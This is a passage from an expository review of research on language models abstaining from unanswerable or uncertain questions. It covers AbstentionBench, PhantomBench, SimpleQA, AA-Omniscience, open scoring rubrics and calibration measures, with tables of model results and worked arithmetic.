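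Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after every stage of training, so each stage can be examined separately. They started from the Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8B | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| Accuracy, 8B | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
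| Recall, 70B | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Accuracy, 70B | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

DPO, a form of preference training, raised recall by 10 points at both sizes. Supervised fine-tuning raised the larger model's average recall and barely changed the smaller one's, but it sharply lowered the smaller model's recall on questions with missing context. Some of the gains may come from training on similar questions, since Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, one of the sources of AbstentionBench.

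Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers teaches models to answer definitively even when they shouldn't. That is plausible, but the Tülu results are weak evidence for it, because reinforcement learning lowered recall by only one or two points. The 20-point drop was in DeepSeek R1 Distill, which learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, so imitating reasoning may lower recall more than the reward does.

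Longer reasoning generally raised accuracy without improving abstention. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy improved on the four mathematics and science sets, while abstention recall stayed flat on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on UMWP, a set of word problems. The inserted "Final Answer:" can't explain that fall, because it was present at every limit. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed a similar pattern on GPQA and MMLU. For o1, recall on GPQA rose from 63% at low reasoning effort to 78% at medium, then fell to 60% at high, and it hardly changed on the other two sets tested.

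Adding a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question, raised abstention recall for both chat and reasoning models. The instructions were to reply "I don't know" if there was too little evidence and to question the user about unclear or mistaken requests. Abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, did not fall much.

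### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty" that a system prompt doesn't fix. Some of their own evidence counts against this. In its reasoning about the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote several times that the length wasn't given, tried lengths such as 5 and 6 metres, and then chose one of the four options anyway. The judge also found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

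*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect that a problem is unsolvable. Five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were given problems from SUM, a set of mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information or the question itself. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

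When the models failed to decline an unsolvable problem, they either invented missing details to reach an answer or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens. On the test set of 284 such problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 16.9%, invented details on 27.8%, and ran out of tokens on 55.3%. Qwen3-8B declined 47.2%, but it also ran out of tokens more often than it made up an answer. AbstentionBench would have cut off this reasoning and prompted the model for a final answer, so some of the answers it counts as failures may come from models that had not yet reached one.

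Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at intermediate points, such as when the model wrote "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. The model could reply "I don't know" at such a point in more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, and in a notable share of those that had ended in a made-up answer. They also asked the models why the problems were unanswerable, and the models often gave the correct reason. Neither result is conclusive. A model may say "I don't know" halfway through because it hasn't finished, and asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is.

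The second method used the model's activations instead of asking it questions. The researchers trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems to tell the two apart from the activations as the model reasoned. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may partly have detected that the model had already written that something was missing, but even then the model would have identified the flaw before it answered.

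The remedy uses the same kind of probe to monitor the reasoning. If the probe's estimate that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with instructions to make no assumptions and to stop and say "I don't know" if something is undefined or missing. The system can also end the reasoning early. The table shows the results on SUM's test set, which also has 284 solvable problems.

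| | Unsolvable problems declined, before | After | Solvable problems right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The models declined far more of the unsolvable problems and lost little accuracy on the solvable ones. They gave the right reason for 84% to 88% of their abstentions, so they weren't just obeying an instruction to give up. On UMWP, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The instruction mattered more than ending the reasoning early. Without the instruction, R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined only 26.1% of the unsolvable SUM problems and made up more answers than before.

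These results are hard to reconcile with a fundamental inability to decline unanswerable questions, at least in mathematics. The models could often find the flaw, and a well-timed reminder got many of them to act on it. But a spoiled mathematics problem contains all the information a model needs to detect the flaw. A reminder wouldn't help a model spot the false premise in the Orwell question if it had never learned who wrote *Tom Sawyer*.

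### Invented terms and names

Questions about things that don't exist test this harder case. Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names for *PhantomBench* by recombining parts of real ones. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and any that didn't abstain counted as a hallucination.

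Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the full test. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Gemma 3 12B had the highest overall rate, 73.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 7.3%.

Some larger models did well when asked whether an invented term existed but still explained it when the question assumed it was real. On a subset of about 1,000 invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was 2.8% when asked whether the term existed and 35.0% when asked what it meant. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the rates were 9.4% and 67.0%. As with the mathematics problems, a model can have the relevant information and not use it. On invented names of events, places and works, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on both questions, with hallucination rates of 29.3% and 28.6%.

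Some explanations of invented terms are sensible guesses rather than serious errors. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as a skin inflammation caused by the drug, even if nobody has used the phrase. The hallucination rates for meaning may therefore be somewhat too high.

PhantomBench supports AbstentionBench's finding that larger models aren't reliably better. Within the Qwen3 family, hallucination rates generally fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. The reasoning models did worse than most of the others, but Jung and Gonen did not compare each one with the model it came from, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B, whose hallucination rate for the meaning of invented terms fell from 54.8% at low effort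 to 41.0% at medium. Those figures exclude attempts that never reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often exceeded its token limit.

Models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Across models and types of question, the correlation was strong for rare real concepts (r = 0.76) and weak for common ones (r = 0.32). This suggests that models respond partly to how unfamiliar a concept is, which could also help them avoid errors on questions about real concepts.

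Jung and Gonen note that chat services that search the web before answering often decline correctly, because the search finds nothing. Their results apply to models answering from memory.

### What abstention recall leaves out

Recall counts only the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues report that precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely declined answerable questions. On a sample of 2,104 questions from Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, an independent version of the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had 66% recall, as in the original, but only 54% precision. If about 45% of those questions were unanswerable, the model declined about 45% of the answerable ones. The two versions use slightly different datasets, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in precision.

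Recall and precision together describe a model at only one level of caution, and a different system prompt can change both. AbstentionBench records only whether the model abstained, not a confidence score, so it doesn't measure discrimination or calibration.

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four substantive options and a fifth, "I abstain from answering". There were two versions of each question, one with a correct option among the four and one with that option replaced by another wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures and is approximate.

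| | Abstains, right option present | Abstains, right option removed | Accuracy when it answers, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
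| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

ChatGPT Astra has far higher recall (the middle column) than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it already abstained more when the questions had a right answer. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that models chose "none of the above" too rarely.

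Wilcox and colleagues call it "false abstention" when a model abstains although the right option is present. The term accurately describes the question, but the model may lack the knowledge to answer it, in which case abstaining is sensible. When Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time. That accuracy doesn't prove that it abstained on the right questions, because it may have more knowledge of the Arctic than the other models. A later section covers how to separate such knowledge from mere caution.

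Recognizing a defective question is a different skill from recognizing when one's own answer is likely to be wrong. A model that points out the missing ladder length may be unable to judge whether its solution to the complete problem is correct. AbstentionBench labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, with no class for answerable questions that are too hard for the model. Tests of real facts such as SimpleQA, which the next section covers, come closer to measuring the second skill.

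Astra's results suggest that a model can be much better at avoiding wrong options when the right one is present than at declining when it is missing. Astra chose a wrong option about 3% of the time when the right one was present and 26% of the time when it was removed. Both figures come from questions that language models wrote and checked, without review by an Arctic scientist.

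## Do benchmark scores reward saying "I don't know"?

Most benchmark scores don't reward saying "I don't know". The usual score is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero points. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever p is above zero.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with birthdays. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses a day at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, it would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, yet still score higher than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

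Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining on any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, because whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Under accuracy scoring, even a model whose confidence identified every one of its errors would gain no points by withholding those answers.

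After pretraining, a model can only guess the answers to many questions. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This limit applies to pretraining, and later training can teach a model to abstain on such questions, but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to do so.

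### SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Its score treats abstentions differently from errors. To build it, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) had one person write each question and another answer it independently. They kept a question only if the two answers matched and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording or conflicting sources.

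A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, i and n are the numbers of responses with each grade, the main score is

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

This score is the harmonic mean of accuracy, c/(c + i + n), and the share of attempted questions that the model got right, c/(c + i), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. It equals 2c/(2c + 2i + n). An error adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so abstaining lowers the score less than answering incorrectly.

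The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Wei and colleagues warn that answering always helps when a model has at least a 50% chance of being right, but the formula gives an even lower threshold, equal to half the current F-score. The F-score is 2c/D, where c is the number of correct answers and D is the total number of questions plus the number attempted. Answering one more question with probability p of being right raises D by 1 and the numerator by 2p on average, and (2c + 2p)/(D + 1) is greater than 2c/D whenever p is above c/D. If a model gets 30 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 40, its F-score is 0.375, so any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right raises its expected score. If it guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right and 30 wrong, its F-score rises to 0.40.

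The table shows how this affects the scores of some models from 2024. The last column, calculated from the others, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
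| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o mini has a slightly better F-score than Claude 3 Haiku, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding this weakness by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error, but someone has to choose the penalty. With a penalty of 9, every model they tested would have scored below zero.

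### SimpleQA Verified

The original question set had problems, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, questions whose sources conflicted, and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. They also balanced the topics and dropped the easiest questions.

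The F-score formula stayed the same, but the grading rules changed. Numerical answers now have an acceptable range, so 8,333 counts as correct when the recorded figure is 8,282. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted, but a similar reply was marked incorrect under the old rules. If a reply hedges but settles on an answer, the grader ignores the hedging and judges the answer.

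Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F-score, 28.3 and 28.2, but attempted very different shares of the questions. Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 54.1% of those right, so it gave a wrong answer to about 16% of all the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and got 28.7% of those right, so it was wrong on about 69%. Someone who wants to avoid false answers therefore can't choose between the two models by F-score alone.

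When choosing among similar questions for the new set, the researchers also favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, which puts those three models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and this selection probably accounts for some of the drop.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

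Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, subtracts errors directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. Besides correct, incorrect and abstained, there is a fourth grade for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and a abstentions, the main score is

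Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The AA-Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains on every question scores 0. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was first with 4.8, and abstaining on everything would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest that an error could lose half a point instead of a full point, but the low scores also reflect how often models answered when they didn't know.

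The test's other headline figure is

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest rates, 26%, and got 16% of the questions right. It answered 26% of the remaining 84% incorrectly, which is about 22% of all questions. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong. A reader could also mistake GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% for the share of questions it got wrong, which was about 49%.

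The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%. The index also rises, from 20 to 40.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, renames the index "net score" and drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new set. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The highest accuracy is 68%, up from 57% in April on the old questions.

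The first- and third-placed models reach their scores by different routes. In the table, the approximate figures follow from the published ones.

| | Right | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 70% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, so it would win on accuracy alone. Gemini 4 Carbon wins when the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A very low hallucination rate may therefore just mean that a model often declines to answer.

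Before each question, the model gets an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but the instruction doesn't specify how much better. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following this instruction, and so is one that answers whenever it is 55% sure. If both are calibrated, the second will score higher, because the first is too cautious for a scoring rule it wasn't given.

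### What popular benchmarks give for an abstention

Tests like these are exceptions. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards: HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests, and the leaderboards of SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks used in these leaderboards gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These included the widely used MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests without that option.

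The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

This survey covers only ten tests, chosen for popularity, and abstention matters little in some of them. One tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as using no commas, which doesn't require knowing obscure facts. The survey is also more than a year old, and at least one popular ranking now accounts for abstention. According to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

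Guessing can lower a model's score under that formula, even though accuracy has twice the weight. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions would get 6 points for accuracy and 3.75 for its non-hallucination rate of 75%, a total of 9.75. If it guessed on the other 30 questions and got 10 right, it would get 7 points for accuracy and none for its non-hallucination rate.

Kalai and colleagues argue more broadly that accuracy-based leaderboards cause hallucination to persist, because developers choose data, methods and models by their leaderboard scores. Leaderboards do create this incentive, but the paper doesn't study how any developer makes those choices. Some developers have clearly accepted lower accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 59.6%, which is hard to explain if their developers cared only about accuracy.

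### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is an open rubric, an explanation within each question of how the test scores errors and abstentions. Benchmark developers could add one to an existing test without writing new questions. A model would then have the information needed to choose between guessing and abstaining.

The rubric has two equivalent forms. One gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts L points for an error. The other gives 0 for an error and t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold L/(1 + L) from the section on selective prediction. For example, a penalty of 3 points in the first form corresponds to 0.75 points for abstaining in the second. Subtracting t from every score in the second form and dividing by 1 − t gives the first. Kalai and colleagues used the second form because they thought it was easier to understand, and a small test of the other wording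 suggested similar performance.

A February 2026 experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested whether SimpleQA would favour or discourage a simple method of reducing hallucination. In this method, called a *two-sample consistency check*, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. This is sample agreement with the minimum of two samples, and it produces a confidence score with only two levels.

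Each cell in the table gives the model's average score without the check, followed by its score with the check. "Closed" means the question doesn't mention the scoring.

| | Closed, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
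| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, so the change would look like a decline on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The first two columns show that GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Roughly four out of five of the answers it lost were wrong.

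With the open rubric, the check improves every score. At a penalty of 1, it raises GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30.

It's unclear how much of this is due to stating the rubric. At a penalty of 1, the check also helps all four models when the question doesn't mention the penalty, so subtracting points for errors is enough to reverse the incentive. The check alone helps GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than the rubric alone does. GPT-5 scores 0.28 with the check and 0.18 with the rubric. The two help Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equally.

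The open rubric seems to make the decisive difference at zero penalty, where the check lowers accuracy under a closed rubric and raises it slightly under an open one, but the two figures come from different procedures. With an open rubric at zero penalty, the researchers didn't let the system abstain. They used another prompt, which asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. The researchers made this adjustment, which is sensible once the rules are known, so the model didn't have to work it out.

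All of the models responded to the rubric by abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy went from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question included an instruction to make a best guess.

The models did not respond enough to the penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that answered only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right would be right at least 75% of the time in the long run, so its average score at a penalty of 3 couldn't fall below zero. A negative score therefore means that the model answered questions it should have left alone. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

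Three of the paper's four authors, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, have worked at OpenAI, which also made SimpleQA and one of the four models. A company whose models hallucinate has some interest in attributing hallucinations to other people's benchmarks. But readers don't have to trust the researchers on the argument about guessing, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The experiment also mainly compares each model with itself, and the researchers say it isn't a controlled comparison between models.

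### Objections to open rubrics

People who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics have the advantage of being closer to ordinary use in this respect. A reliable assistant should work out that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than a mistake about what an acronym stands for. An open rubric doesn't test that judgement. A closed rubric with a suitable penalty for each question could, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

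Grading with only three outcomes also leaves no room for hedged answers. "It was probably 1816, but check" can be more useful than either "1816" or "I don't know", but the SimpleQA graders treat it exactly like "1816", so the model gets no credit for the warning if the year is wrong. OpenAI recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, which the experiment did not try. Kalai and colleagues would like evaluations that can handle phrases such as "I would guess".

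Another objection is that following a stated rubric may be a separate skill. To do well, a model has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the threshold and act on the result. A model with excellent confidence scores could fail at the last step, as some reasoning models do when they notice that a problem lacks information and answer it anyway. Another model could learn to abstain at a particular rate whenever it reads the word "penalty", without much idea of which answers are wrong. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by collecting a confidence score separately and applying the threshold outside the model. If those decisions scored higher than the model's own, the model would be failing to use information it has.

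Researchers could use open rubrics to test calibration by trying several penalties. If a calibrated model answers a set of questions at a threshold of 50% but declines them at 75%, it should get between 50% and 75% of them right. The published averages don't show whether models do this, because a score at one penalty depends on how much the model knows, how well it ranks its answers and how confident it must be before it answers.

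### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper from September 2026, argues that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score, that leaderboards should add a column for it, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a gap in a paper's methods. These changes don't require new scoring rules. Calculating calibration requires only a confidence score for each answer and a label for whether the answer is correct, and most benchmarks already provide the label.

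The paper reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. Every report gives results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration. The review is illustrative, and the paper notes that it may have missed isolated cases.

The paper's central argument is more about discrimination than calibration. It compares two hypothetical models that are both right 90% of the time and favors the one whose confidence is lower on its wrong answers. A model that always states 90% confidence would also have an ECE of zero, so a leaderboard would need to report AUROC as well as ECE to distinguish the two. The paper nonetheless describes AUROC as less useful for deployment.

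Reporting calibration error also can't replace a penalty for wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam already reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues looked. They point out that a model could answer every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence and have no calibration error. Users who ignored the stated confidence would still get a false answer every time.

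SimpleQA shows that collecting the extra numbers is practical. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and found that accuracy was consistently well below the stated confidence. They also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview, the two roughly matched. On the same questions, then, o1-preview was overconfident in its stated percentages but about right when judged by answer frequency, so a leaderboard would have to specify which confidence score its calibration column uses.

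## Does an abstention score show knowledge of one's errors or only caution?

An abstention rate alone can't distinguish knowledge of one's errors from caution. The rate depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly, how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and how high its confidence must be before it answers. To separate these factors, researchers need the answers the model would have given to the questions it declined.

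### A bold model and a cautious one

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. A bold version of the model gives 54 of those 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. A cautious version gives 30 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The last two columns show their scores when a wrong answer loses L points.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when it answers | L = 1 | L = 3 |
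|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 54 | 20 | 26 | 73% | 34 | −6 |
| Cautious | 30 | 4 | 66 | 88% | 26 | 18 |

The cautious version withholds 36 of the 40 wrong answers, while the bold version withholds 20. But the cautious version also withholds half of its right answers, so the higher count does not by itself show that it is better at identifying errors. The bold version scores higher when L is below 1.5 and lower when L is above it.

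*Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to separate how well people notice something from how readily they report it, treats the two versions as the same model with different thresholds. Assume that confidence follows a normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the *sensitivity*, d′:

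d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers that the model gives, F is the share of wrong answers that it gives, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The bold version has H = 0.90 and F = 0.50, so d′ = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The cautious version has H = 0.50 and F = 0.10, so d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28.

AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. The difference between the two confidences has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is about 0.82 for both versions.

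The AUROC estimate relies heavily on the normal assumption. If we know only that the bold version gives 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, depending on how confidence ranks the answers on each side of the threshold.

The abstention rate also depends on how much the model knows. If the bold version could get only 20 of the 100 questions right, but kept the same threshold and the same two distributions, it would give 18 right answers and 40 wrong ones. It would abstain on 42 questions instead of 26 without being any more cautious. A model that could get 60 right could match the cautious version's 66 abstentions by declining questions at random, but it would then give about 20 right answers and 14 wrong ones.

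### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

OpenAI uses two of its own models to show how accuracy scores reward guessing. On SimpleQA, the two models had almost the same accuracy but very different error rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points. But at a penalty of 1 point, it would score −4 per 100 questions, so even GPT-5-mini answered too often for that penalty.

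A comparison with random abstention shows whether GPT-5-mini chose its abstentions well. If GPT-5-mini would get 24% right when it had to answer everything, like o4-mini, then abstaining at random on 52% of the questions would leave it with right answers on 11.5%. It actually gave right answers on 22%, so under this assumption it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

That inference depends on the assumed 24%. If GPT-5-mini's forced-answer accuracy were 46%, random abstention would also leave it with 22% right, and its abstentions would show only caution.

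Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, and their results can be used to check the assumption. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. When told to make a best guess, it abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, close to the assumed figure. If its abstentions in the first run had been random, it would have got 8.0% right, half of what it achieved.

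GPT-5-mini therefore gave about 73% of its available right answers and 27% of its wrong ones. Assuming normal distributions, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. The estimate counts the remaining 1.5% of abstentions as errors and assumes that the model's right answers in the first run were also right in the second.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an AUROC of only about 0.7. It got 37% of the ordinary questions right and about 30% wrong, and it got 46% right when it had to guess. So on the ordinary questions it gave about 80% of its right answers but also more than half of its wrong ones. The figures are rounded, so the estimate is rough.

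The calculation is impossible for o4-mini because it abstained on only 2.6% of the questions in the new run. Its confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones as well as GPT-5-mini's does, or not at all. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5-mini is more cautious and abstains on questions it is more likely to get wrong, but not that it is better than o4-mini at recognizing its own errors.

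The new run also shows that o4-mini's lead in accuracy depended on the models being allowed to abstain. It got 20.6% of the ordinary questions right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%, but when both models had to guess, it got 20.2% to GPT-5-mini's 21.8%. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Asking again after each abstention

A researcher can also force an answer right after the model declines. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. The model first answered or replied "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it had to give its best guess.

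The Arctic test from an earlier section had no such step. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right option and got about 92% of the rest right. If it would get 40% right when forced to answer, it selected very well: out of every 100 questions, it answered 34 of the 40 it would get right and only 3 of the 60 it would get wrong. If it would get 92% right, its selection was no better than abstaining at random.

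Zong and colleagues tried to improve abstention with a prompt. They asked the model for its confidence, told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, and added five principles about honesty, evidence and responsibility. They then removed one part at a time. They measured the results with *Youden's J*, the share of wrong answers that the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if it abstains at random.

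The table shows GPT-5 mini's results. The last column and some of the shares are calculated from the published figures, and the last column also uses the normal assumption.

| | Questions answered | J | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 0.44 | 81% | 36% | 0.81 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 0.33 | 94% | 61% | 0.81 |
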